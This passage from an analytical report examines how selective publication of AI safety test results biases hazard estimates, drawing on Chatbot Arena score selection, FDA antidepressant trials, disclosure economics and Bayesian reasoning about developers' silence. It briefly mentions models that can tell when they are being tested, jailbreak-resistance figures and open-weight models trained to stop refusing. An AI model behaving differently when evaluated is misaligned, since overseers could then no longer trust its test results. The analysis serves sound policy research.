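Evaluators tested 40% of systems in the illustration, but published coverage can be far lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story on the count. Only nine models had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

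If the 31 published results were the only evidence, the upper and lower bounds on the hazard rate would be 96 percentage points apart. Even if none of the 31 showed a hazard, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 96%.

However, the count only measures whether companies disclosed tests, and they could have run some privately. Outsiders can also test models when developers publish no results, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. And a count of releases gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. The share of Chinese models that somebody has tested is therefore probably higher than 3.6%, and the share among important models is probably higher still.

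Outsiders cannot connect some test results to a particular model. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated nine of them medium risk and three low risk. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous. An analyst estimating the overall rate of risk can use anonymous results almost as well as named ones, but they don't help a customer choose between two of the models.

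Coverage also differs between companies, so the published results don't fairly represent even Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, but even Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so its figure cannot show whether American ones do better. The leading US companies publish system cards for their main models, but a fair comparison would have to include every smaller release, as the Chinese count does. Broader surveys suggest that thin reporting is not limited to China. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, as of July 2024. About 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and 85% of those sections contained nothing of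 substance, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. Only about 2% of cards therefore described any risk, and describing a risk is a much lower standard than publishing a test result. Many of these models come from individuals, though, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies.

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so their filings offer evidence of which AI risks large companies make public. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents in which AI systems caused harm with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk types behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large,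 such as damage to the information that people rely on. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings describe kinds of risk rather than test results for particular models, but they illustrate the concern behind Rubin's distinction, that whether information reaches the public depends on what the information is. An analyst who built a list of AI risks from these filings would cover the dangers to shareholders well but miss almost all the dangers to everyone else.

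### Publishing the best of many results

Selection can affect which results are published as well as which systems are tested. A developer might test a model several times, or test several versions of it, and publish whichever result looks best. The clearest demonstration comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that measures popularity, not safety. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula much like item response theory, except that each model is matched against another model instead of a task.

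Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and withhold the scores they disliked. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

Each score is an estimate with some random error, so picking the highest of N scores favours versions that were lucky as well as versions that were good. If β̂ₖ is the estimated score of version k, then

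E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

whenever N is at least 2, the versions are comparable and the scores vary at all. To measure the effect on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four competing models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

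The practice works because the gap between the identical copies is well within their margins of error, about 20 points either way. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, luck alone would make the best of 27 identical models score roughly 20 points too high. The model that earned a published score may also differ from the one people use. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the Llama 4 model that did well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public.

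Arena, the leaderboard's operator, disputes parts of the paper, including a claim that private testing can raise a score by 100 points or more. That claim comes from a simulation, and the paper's simulated figures are hard to reconcile with each other. Several of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on the simulation and is enough to show that choosing among scores biases the result upwards.

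The same problem can affect safety tests. Suppose a hazardous model passes a noisy test one time in five. A developer that runs the test five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass to publish. A reader who sees only the pass needs to know how many times the developer ran the test to judge how strong the evidence is. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions a company can test at once.

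### What the FDA's files revealed about antidepressants

Nobody can yet say what the missing AI results would have shown, but in medicine researchers have been able to find out what missing results showed. Drug companies must report the results of their main trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved, whether or not they publish them in a journal. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then searched the medical literature for each trial.

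The FDA regarded 38 of the trials as positive, and journals had published 37 of those. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, 22 of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results were unpublished, and 11 of the 14 published ones gave the impression of a positive result. A doctor who read the journals would have concluded that 94% of trials succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The published trials also overstated the drugs' effect by 32%.

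Manski's bounds can be checked against these numbers because the true share of positive trials is known. Journals had published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of the 51 appeared positive. If those reports were accurate, the share of positive trials among all 74 would have to lie between 65% and 96%. The true share, 51%, is outside that range because 11 of the published results were misleading, and bounds on missing data cannot correct for that. With the FDA's verdicts on the same 51 trials, the range becomes 50% to 81%, and the true share is near the bottom of it. Only one of the 23 unpublished trials was positive, compared with 37 of the 51 published ones, so assuming that unpublished trials resembled published ones would have put the success rate at 73%.

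The bias also distorted comparisons between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials left unpublished ranged from 0% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. The drugs' apparent effects shrank by 10% to 41% when researchers used the FDA's data instead of the journals'. A ranking based on published trials would thus have placed some drugs too high because of their missing results. Even fluoxetine's effect shrank by 10%, because the published articles reported results selectively.

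Companies could also hide a bad result by averaging it with others. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 23 of the 74 trials were published only in articles that combined several trials. Readers could find the individual result on the original question, whether the drug worked better than a placebo, for only 22% of those trials. An AI developer can hide a failure in the same way by reporting one average safety score across a family of models or several kinds of danger.

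The problem has since shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the study for four newer antidepressants with 30 trials. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with only 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. They also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much. Between the two groups of drugs, journals had begun to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law had made companies report results. The study cannot prove that these rules caused the improvement, but registration lets outsiders see that a trial exists, so they can count the trials whose results are missing.

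AI developers may behave better or worse than drug companies did. The antidepressant studies show how large the error can be when the party with the most to gain decides what to publish. That error could be detected only with the FDA's files, not from the published results alone. SemiAnalysis could count the missing results, but it had no comparable files to show what those results would have been.

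### Which way the bias runs

The reported rate is too low if h₀ is greater than h₁ and too high if h₀ is smaller. There are reasonable arguments for both, and the identity does not show that closed systems must be worse than they look.

The reported rate is probably too low for capability risks at the frontier. The strongest models are closed, and developers use stronger ones internally that outsiders have never tested. In CAISI's comparison, the closed Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits than the open-weight GLM-5.2. An analyst who could test only open-weight models would have missed the more dangerous model and underestimated how well AI systems can attack software.

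For misuse, leaving out closed systems can have the opposite effect. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse and suspend accounts, but anyone with the weights of an open model can train it to stop refusing. If evaluators mostly test open-weight models because those are easy to get, their results might overstate how readily the average system will help a criminal. A closed model could therefore be more dangerous than the tested average because of its hacking skill, but less open to misuse by the public, so the analyst has to consider h₀ separately for each risk.

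The estimate also depends on which systems are counted. Evaluators have limited time and spend it on the models that worry them most. Most of the 857 Chinese releases are unlikely to be as capable as the few that government institutes have chosen to test, and many date from years when no model could do much harm. So across all releases, the untested systems are probably safer than the tested ones. If untested systems in the 100-system example were a third as likely to be hazardous as tested ones, the reported 10% would overstate the true rate of 6%.

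Limited test data also suggest that the models of quiet developers shouldn't all be treated alike. In November 2025 the AI company Holistic AI measured how well models resisted jailbreaks, and TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* lists its results. MiniMax M2 resisted every attempt, as did Claude. DeepSeek's model resisted 87%, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42% and Alibaba's QwQ-32B 32%. All four Chinese developers are among the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count. One vendor's year-old test of a few models can't establish how safe Chinese models are in general, but it suggests that a model without published results might be among the best or the worst.

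On balance, the danger of underestimating risk seems greater for the most capable systems, which are likely to cause a disproportionate share of the harm from AI. One untested system in this group could outweigh hundreds of harmless ones in the total. A hazard rate for a small group of leading systems is therefore more useful than one for all releases, and it is also easier to estimate precisely. If evaluators have tested eight of the ten most capable systems, the bounds on the group's rate are only 20 percentage points apart, no matter how many minor models remain untested.

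A random sample would help with the rest. If evaluators picked 10 of the 60 untested systems at random and found 3 hazardous, they would have a rough but unbiased estimate of h₀, which they could never get by testing more systems that developers had volunteered. They can do this now for models with open weights. For closed models, they would need the cooperation of every developer whose system was selected, and each refusal would bring back the original problem of leaving closed systems out.

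### How to report systems without results

The simplest remedy is to list untested systems alongside tested ones. An institute that publishes a table of results can decide in advance which systems belong in it, such as every model above a certain size or from certain developers, and give each one a row whether or not it has results. Entries without a score should distinguish "not tested", "tested, result not published" and "tested, inconclusive". Where partial results exist, the institute can follow CAISI, which marked its estimated score for DeepSeek V4 Pro as an estimate. If a developer supplied a result, the institute can note that too, along with the number of versions and attempts behind it.

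A hazard rate should be reported with the number of systems tested and the number left untested. For the 100-system example, this takes only one more line: "4 of 40 tested systems were hazardous; 60 were not tested; the rate for all 100 is between 4% and 64%." The shorter statement "10% of tested systems are hazardous" is correct but easy to misread, and "10% of systems are hazardous" is wrong. An analyst who prefers a single estimate can add it, with the value of h₀ that she assumed. Untested systems should have no rank, since placing them at the top or bottom would imply a result that nobody has.

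Trend lines are the easiest to get wrong, because a change in which systems are tested looks just like a change in risk. Suppose next year's 100 systems are exactly as dangerous as this year's, but two developers each refuse access to a hazardous system that evaluators would otherwise have tested. Evaluators then find 2 hazardous systems among 38, and a chart of the reported rate shows a drop from 10% to 5%. The bounds move from 4–64% to 2–64%, and because the upper bound is unchanged, readers have no reason to think risk has fallen. Plotting the range as a shaded band, with the share tested underneath, makes the loss of access visible.

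Recent months on any chart should be read with particular care, because 22 of the 31 Chinese releases with published results got them only after launch. The newest models will therefore have the fewest results, and the end of the line may rise as tests come in. A chart of the most capable model to date is also limited to models that somebody has tested and reported, so it should be labelled "highest tested capability", since the true frontier may already be above the line.

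## What can be inferred from a developer's silence

An analyst who gives untested systems their own row in a table still has to decide what to believe about them. Often she knows only that the developer has published no safety results. This doesn't show whether the developer ran any tests, but it may still be evidence about the system, because a developer with good results has an obvious reason to publish them. Economists have studied this inference since about 1980, mostly for sellers who know more than buyers about their products. Their models imply anything from assuming the worst to assuming almost nothing, depending on why a seller might keep quiet.

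### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers have models whose risk of causing some serious harm is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Each developer knows its own figure, can prove it at no cost, and wants readers to think its risk is low. Readers know the five figures but not which belongs to whom. If nobody publishes, they can only assume the average, 30%, for everyone. The developers at 10% and 20% look worse than they are, so they publish, and this raises the average of those who remain:

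| Developers still silent | What readers assume about them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% | 30% | 10% and 20% |
| 30, 40 and 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 40 and 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | Nobody |

Economists use the term unravelling for the process that ends with only the worst developer staying silent, and readers knowing that it is the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller whose boxes could each hold from 0 to 100 apples. A buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said so. The buyer should also read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same logic, a developer that reports a risk of "no more than 40%" should expect readers to assume 40%.

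Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extends the argument to any interested party trying to persuade a decision-maker, including a regulated firm and its regulator. His proof is short. Let r be a developer's true risk and r̂ the estimate that readers form from whatever it reports. The developer can always get r̂ = r by reporting everything, so it never settles for a higher estimate:

r̂ ≤ r

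But readers who understand the developer's motives are right on average:

E[r̂] = E[r]

If an estimate is never above the truth and equals it on average, it can never be below it either, so r̂ = r for every developer. Readers reach this estimate by assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

If this argument held for AI, a law against lying would be enough, and readers would learn nothing more from a law requiring developers to publish their results. But the argument depends on several strong assumptions. Publishing must be free, and readers must be able to check what a developer publishes. They must also know that the developer has results, be sceptical enough to assume the worst about unpublished results, and agree with the developer about which results are good news.

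Outsiders already cannot check some benchmark scores. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. A score for an open-weight model is like the diamond's weight, because outsiders can rerun the test, while a score for a closed model that only its developer may test is closer to the boast. If readers would discount that score, the developer of a safe closed model gains little by publishing it, so the developer's silence is less suspicious.

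When a quality is hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a breakdown. Buyers then have reason to suspect a seller who offers less than full cover, just as they would suspect one who leaves the label off. An AI developer could accept liability for specified harms, and readers could learn something from a refusal. But a warranty is worth only what the seller can afford to pay, so this would work better for leaked customer data than for a catastrophe.

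### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the result: the higher the cost, the better a firm's news must be before the firm will publish it. Suppose developers' risk levels are spread evenly from 10% to 50%, and publishing hurts a developer as much as having readers raise their estimate by c percentage points. A developer with risk t is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet when

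t + c = (t + 50) / 2, which gives t = 50 − 2c

The right-hand side of the first equation is the average risk of all developers above t, which sceptical readers assign to any silent developer. If c is 5 points, developers above 40% stay silent and readers estimate their risk at 45%. If c is 10, developers above 30% stay silent and readers estimate their risk at 40%, which is too high for a developer at 31%. If c is 20, nobody publishes, so readers assign every developer the average risk of the whole group.

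AI developers face such costs. Preparing results for publication takes staff time and can delay a launch, and detailed results may help attackers or competitors. Some of these costs fall over time. Zhu's lecture slides on the model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggest that this could explain why firms report some figures late. Most of the Chinese safety results that SemiAnalysis found likewise appeared only after launch. A developer's silence on launch day is therefore weaker evidence than silence six months later.

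Noisy tests also make silence more common. Richarson describes Verrecchia's later finding that firms publish more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it then harms them more. If a model can tell when it is being tested, a good score for honesty persuades few readers, so even a developer with a good score may not think it worth publishing.

A company's general policy can also explain why it says nothing about a particular model. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith points out that a firm would do best to commit in advance never to disclose, because publishing costs money and cannot improve the estimate the firm expects from sceptical readers, who are right on average. A company with such a policy would withhold its best results along with its worst. Readers can learn more from silence when the company usually publishes.

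These models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, but that is doubtful for dangerous capabilities. A high hacking score appeals to customers who want to secure their software, but it can also lead to government restrictions, like those the US imposed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news for a firm can provoke another party to act against it, so the firm may disclose only middling values. A developer that publishes no cyber results might therefore have an unusually weak or unusually strong model.

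### When there may be nothing to publish

Readers may not know whether a developer has any results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not harm the business. He argues that some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so outsiders cannot distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extend the model.

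Let p be the chance that a developer has no results, and μ the average risk of all developers. Of those with results, let F be the share that withhold them and m the average risk of that share. The correct estimate for a silent developer is then

R = (p·μ + (1 − p)·F·m) / (p + (1 − p)·F)

Suppose each of the five developers has an even chance of having no results. If the two worst withhold theirs, R is about 34%. The developer at 30% would rather publish than have readers assume 34%, and the one at 40% would rather withhold, so no developer has a reason to change its decision. If the chance of having no results is only one in ten, the developer at 40% publishes too, leaving only the one at 50% withholding, and R rises to 43%.

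The readers' estimate of 34% is correct on average, but it is too high for untested systems, whose average risk is 30%, and too low for the two developers that are hiding something, whose average is 45%. It may also discourage testing, because a developer that can plausibly say it ran no tests gets a lower estimate than one known to be withholding results.

Which explanation fits depends on the developer. Smith thinks cost is the more likely reason when a firm clearly has the information, and doubts that a firm could have no useful information about its own earnings. It is similarly hard to believe that a leading AI company has no idea how well its new model can hack, but a small company that adapts someone else's model may well not know.

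Outsiders can sometimes find out afterwards whether a silent developer had information it didn't disclose. Kwon observes that if investors learn bad news independently and managers then reveal that things are less bad than feared, the managers probably already had the information. The same would apply if CAISI published a poor result for a model and the developer responded within days with a better one from its own earlier tests.

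Developers often report some results and omit others, and readers should then judge the omissions less harshly. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only a few of the many facts a salesman knows. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a system card gives ten comparable safety scores out of forty, the lowest of them 92%. A sceptical reader should assume that the other thirty scores are at most 92%, but has no reason to assume they are zero.

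### How far silence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule combines these considerations without requiring the analyst to decide which model is right. She needs an estimate of how common hazardous systems are, and of how often developers of hazardous and of safe systems keep quiet. Suppose that 10% of systems are hazardous, and that developers are silent about 90% of the hazardous ones and 50% of the safe ones. Of 100 systems, 9 are then hazardous and silent and 45 are safe and silent:

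P(hazardous | silent) = 9 / (9 + 45) ≈ 17%

The estimate rises from 10% to 17%, which is worth knowing but far from proof. Five out of six silent systems are still safe. The result changes a great deal with the rates of silence:

| Silent if hazardous | Silent if safe | Silent overall | Estimate for a silent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 54% | 17% |
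| 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 86% | 6% |

The top row resembles complete unravelling. In the bottom row, silence is reassuring. This could happen if developers tested only their powerful models and left many small, harmless ones unreported.

Analysts rarely know how often developers of hazardous systems keep quiet, but they can often count how many developers are silent overall. This count alone limits the inference. The silent hazardous systems cannot outnumber all the hazardous ones, so

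P(hazardous | silent) ≤ h / s₀

where h is the share of all systems that are hazardous and s₀ the share that are silent. In the SemiAnalysis count, about 96% of Chinese releases were silent. If 10% of all the releases were hazardous, the estimate for a silent one could be at most 10.4%, even if every hazardous release were among them. When almost everyone is silent, a reader learns almost nothing from any one developer's silence. The leading US companies, by contrast, publish system cards for their main models, so if one of them launched a flagship without a card, readers would have good reason to worry.

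Silence can be very strong evidence where publishing is normal. In the FDA's antidepressant files, a negative or questionable trial was about 23 times as likely to go unpublished as a positive one. A doctor who knew only that a trial was unpublished could have been 96% sure that it was negative or questionable. In the AI example, a developer is only 1.8 times as likely to stay silent about a hazardous system as about a safe one, though nobody has measured the real figure.

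Repeated silence is easy to overcount. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a developer is careless and multiplies the odds by 1.8 for each of ten models without results. She ends up 98% sure that the developer is careless, although a single company policy could explain all ten cases. Some laws let an authority presume the worst about a firm that refuses inspection. Such a rule may be useful for making firms cooperate even where refusal is weak evidence.

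### Whether readers are sceptical enough

All of these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in an experiment with pairs of players. In each pair, a sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then acted on what she had or hadn't learned. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for a seller facing lenient buyers. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback on how they had done. The researchers also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected more leniency tended to withhold more.

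A little leniency is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose 60% of readers assume that any silent developer is average, at 30%, while the rest work out correctly who is silent. If the developers at 40% and 50% keep quiet, the sceptics put them at 45%, and the average estimate across all readers is

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 45% = 36%

The developer at 40% now does better by keeping quiet, even though it could prove its figure for free, and the loss falls on the readers who trust it.

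Readers of AI safety reports may interpret silence better than participants in laboratory experiments because many are professionals, or worse because they get little feedback. Experimenters can tell a receiver the hidden number after each round, but a forecaster may wait years to learn how dangerous an untested model was, if she ever finds out.

Mandatory disclosure can provide evidence from outside the laboratory about how much investors infer from silence. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 field study by Downar and colleagues of a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. If investors had already inferred everything from companies' silence, they would have learned nothing from the new figures, and companies would have had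 little new reason to change. The cut is therefore some evidence against complete unravelling, but it isn't conclusive, because the rule also put the figures in front of campaigners and journalists, whose attention might have been enough to prompt the cut.

A duty to disclose doesn't guarantee useful information if companies can choose their words. British companies must describe their principal risks in their annual reports, and *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify what 9,821 of these reports said about AI. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained risk disclosure that the researchers judged substantive, meaning that it described a specific mechanism and concrete measures. Their example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business",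 which almost any company could print without revealing anything. The 4.3% figure is rough, because the classifier agreed only moderately with human readers on finer distinctions, but it is far below 41.2%.

### Silence among the largest companies

Saeri and colleagues looked for public statements about AI risk from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents and checked whether each company had acknowledged any of 24 risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't say what it was doing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

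The study concludes that outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its AI risks well but says nothing from one that doesn't manage them at all. A Bayesian update on a company's silence requires knowing how often careful companies keep quiet and how often careless ones do, and nobody knows either rate. The companies' documents do not supply these rates, because the researchers measured what companies said and not what they did. The researchers emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and 16 responded.

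Some companies, such as those in mining, may say little about AI risks because AI matters less to their business. Among the 100 largest companies, those in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, acknowledged 7.1 risks on average, while a group made up mostly of farming, mining, construction and general manufacturing companies acknowledged 0.6. More generally, companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts had judged their sector vulnerable to it.

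Exposure doesn't fully explain which risks companies acknowledge, though. Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination by AI systems, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system acts against human goals or values. None of the 100 acknowledged that developers racing each other could release unsafe systems, a risk that experts ranked among the most severe. Across all the risks it compared, the study found no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

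The silence of eleven developers about misalignment does not show that their models are misaligned. When 85% of a group is silent, the bound h / s₀ allows only a weak inference about any one member. The pattern is more informative about the group. Companies readily name risks that the public already associates with AI, and a reader who relied on them for a list of dangers would miss some of the worst. The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly listed, so it can't show how the best-known AI developers compare.

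Saeri and colleagues add a reason why even careful companies might keep quiet. Because disclosing AI risks is not yet the norm, companies that do so gain little credit and may attract criticism. This is Verrecchia's cost of disclosure, and it should fall as more companies publish, which would make silence rarer and more informative.

### Silence with another cause

A developer may also keep quiet because someone else wants it to, as when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay British testing of their new models. Suppose such a request silences half of all developers regardless of how dangerous their systems are, and the rest behave as before. Developers of hazardous systems are then silent 95% of the time and developers of safe ones 75%:

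P(hazardous | silent) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 12%

The estimate barely rises above the original 10%. If the analyst knows that a particular developer received the request and would have stayed silent whatever its results, she should ignore its silence.

The request may still be evidence about the model. If officials are four times as likely to restrict a hazardous system as a safe one, an analyst who put the chance that a system is hazardous at 10% should raise it to 31% on learning of the restriction. The analyst could reasonably think the model more dangerous without thinking any worse of its developer. If officials restrict every new frontier model, as one official told Politico they did, a restriction isn't evidence that one frontier model is more hazardous than another.

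Security is a better reason for withholding details than for saying nothing at all. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can acknowledge that its AI systems have security vulnerabilities without describing its defences. A developer could also state that it tested for a given danger, when it tested, and which outside body saw the results, while keeping the attack methods secret. An analyst who sees only public documents would also count a developer as silent if it had reported privately. California, for example, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which does not make the reports public.

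Grossman's argument applies to a developer's reasons for withholding results as well as to the results themselves. A developer with a good reason gains by giving it, if it can do so easily and others can confirm it. Readers can therefore be more suspicious of a developer that offers no explanation than of one that points to a request the government has acknowledged. This does not hold if the government may have forbidden the developer to mention the request, since even an innocent developer would then have to stay silent about its reason.

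## Choosing a default risk level for an untested system

A regulator deciding whether to allow an untested system, or an insurer setting a premium for one, eventually needs a numerical estimate of its risk. Some decisions cannot wait for evidence about the system, so they require a default estimate, which later evidence may replace. The decision-maker can ignore the system's risk, borrow an estimate from other systems, infer something from the developer's silence, or assume the worst.

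### Five possible defaults

Setting an untested system's risk to zero, or leaving it blank, takes no data and no work, which is probably why it is so common. This default favours developers of untested systems over developers of tested ones, and most of all those whose systems would have failed. A developer can exploit it by running no tests and refusing access to outside testers. It does little damage for most small models, because their actual risk is close to zero, but it is a poor default for the few systems that could do serious harm.

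The next simplest choice is the average of the tested systems. In the example of 100 systems, 4 of the 40 tested ones were hazardous, so each untested system is assigned a 10% chance of being hazardous. This requires sound test results and assumes that tested and untested systems are equally dangerous on average, which is doubtful at the frontier. A developer that knows its system is worse than 10% has a reason to avoid testing, because the default understates the system's risk. Developers can also lower the average by submitting harmless models for testing. Another 40 would reduce the rate to 4 in 80, or 5%, and make every untested system look safer.

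An analyst can often do better by looking at the tested systems that most resemble the untested one. Before CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, for instance, a forecaster could have found tested models with similar coding scores and assumed similar hacking skill. If only five tested models are close matches and two of them are hazardous, a rate of 40% is too unreliable to use alone, but she can blend it with the general average. Giving the 10% average the weight of ten models produces an estimate of

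(10 × 0.1 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 20%

The difficulty is deciding which systems count as similar. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is a popular yardstick, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it is among the things companies disclose least. Compute is also an incomplete guide because, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out, a model's capabilities depend on its architecture, data and training methods too. Similar capability is also weak evidence of similar safeguards, which varied widely in Holistic AI's jailbreak tests. A developer's record helps in judging safeguards, but using it favours established companies over newcomers, and a company with a bad record could release its next model through a new subsidiary.

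A silence-adjusted estimate starts from the average and raises it because the developer has published nothing. With the rates of silence assumed earlier, which are partly guesswork, an average of 10% rises to 17%. This method favours companies that publish and is unfair to those with an innocent reason for keeping quiet, such as a small budget or a government request. A developer can easily avoid the increase by publishing a safety report with nothing useful in it, unless the analyst counts such a report as silence.

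Assuming the worst credible case means treating the system as hazardous until someone shows otherwise. This requires no data about the system, but somebody has to decide which dangers are credible, and the developer's rivals benefit from a long list. The default favours large companies that can afford tests and developers of open-weight models, which outsiders can test for them. It also gives other developers a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. As an estimate, it is usually wrong. If 10% of untested systems are hazardous, for example, it misclassifies the other 90%.

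### When the choice changes the decision

How much the default matters depends on what the regulator would do with it. Let p be the probability that the system is hazardous, L the loss that a restriction would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the restriction, including the benefits users would miss. A restriction prevents an expected loss of p × L, so it is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

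A regulator should restrict an untested system if its chance of being hazardous exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the restriction and L is the loss it would prevent. If the restriction costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, the threshold is 5%. For the same loss, the threshold is 15% if the restriction costs $15 million and 50% if it costs $50 million.

| Default | Threshold 5% | Threshold 15% | Threshold 50% |
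|---|---|---|---|
| Average of tested systems (10%) | Restrict | Allow | Allow |
| Silence-adjusted estimate (17%) | Restrict | Restrict | Allow |
| Worst credible case (100%) | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

The choice between a default of 10% and one of 17% matters only if the regulator's threshold for restricting a system lies between them. At a threshold of 5% or 50%, both defaults lead to the same decision, so spending a year measuring how often developers of hazardous systems keep quiet would improve the estimate without changing the decision. A default of zero is different because it never justifies a restriction, however small its burden.

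Regulators rarely know L and C precisely, and this uncertainty can matter more than the choice of default. If a restriction costs $15 million but the loss could be anything from $30 million to $300 million, the threshold is somewhere between 5% and 50%, which covers the whole table. Regulators can also easily combine the probability of one harm with the loss from another. Far fewer systems could cause a catastrophe than could fail an ordinary safety test, so multiplying the 10% in this example by the cost of a catastrophe would justify almost any restriction on almost any system.

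The threshold also depends on the restriction. Suppose that monitoring a system's use costs $1 million and would prevent $60 million of harm if the system is hazardous, while a ban costs $30 million and would prevent $100 million. If the probability that the system is hazardous is 17%, monitoring yields an expected net gain of $9.2 million and a ban an expected net loss of $13 million. At 100%, the ban is better, with a net gain of $70 million compared with $59 million for monitoring. A regulator can therefore justify a cheap measure at a much lower probability of hazard than it would need to justify a ban.

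### What a test is worth

A regulator can also demand a test before deciding. A perfect test would let it restrict only hazardous systems, at an expected cost of p × C. Without one, it has to choose between accepting the expected loss and restricting the system, whichever is cheaper. The most it should pay for the test is the difference:

V = min(p × L, C) − p × C

With a loss of $100 million and a restriction that costs $15 million, the three defaults give very different values:

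| Default | Best choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Allow | $10 million | $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| 17% | Restrict | $15 million | $2.55 million | $12.45 million |
| 100% | Restrict | $15 million | $15 million | $0 |

The test is worth most when p is close to the threshold, where the regulator is least sure what to do. In the bottom row, a regulator that was certain the system was hazardous would have nothing to learn from a test, even though people who favour a worst-case default usually want more testing.

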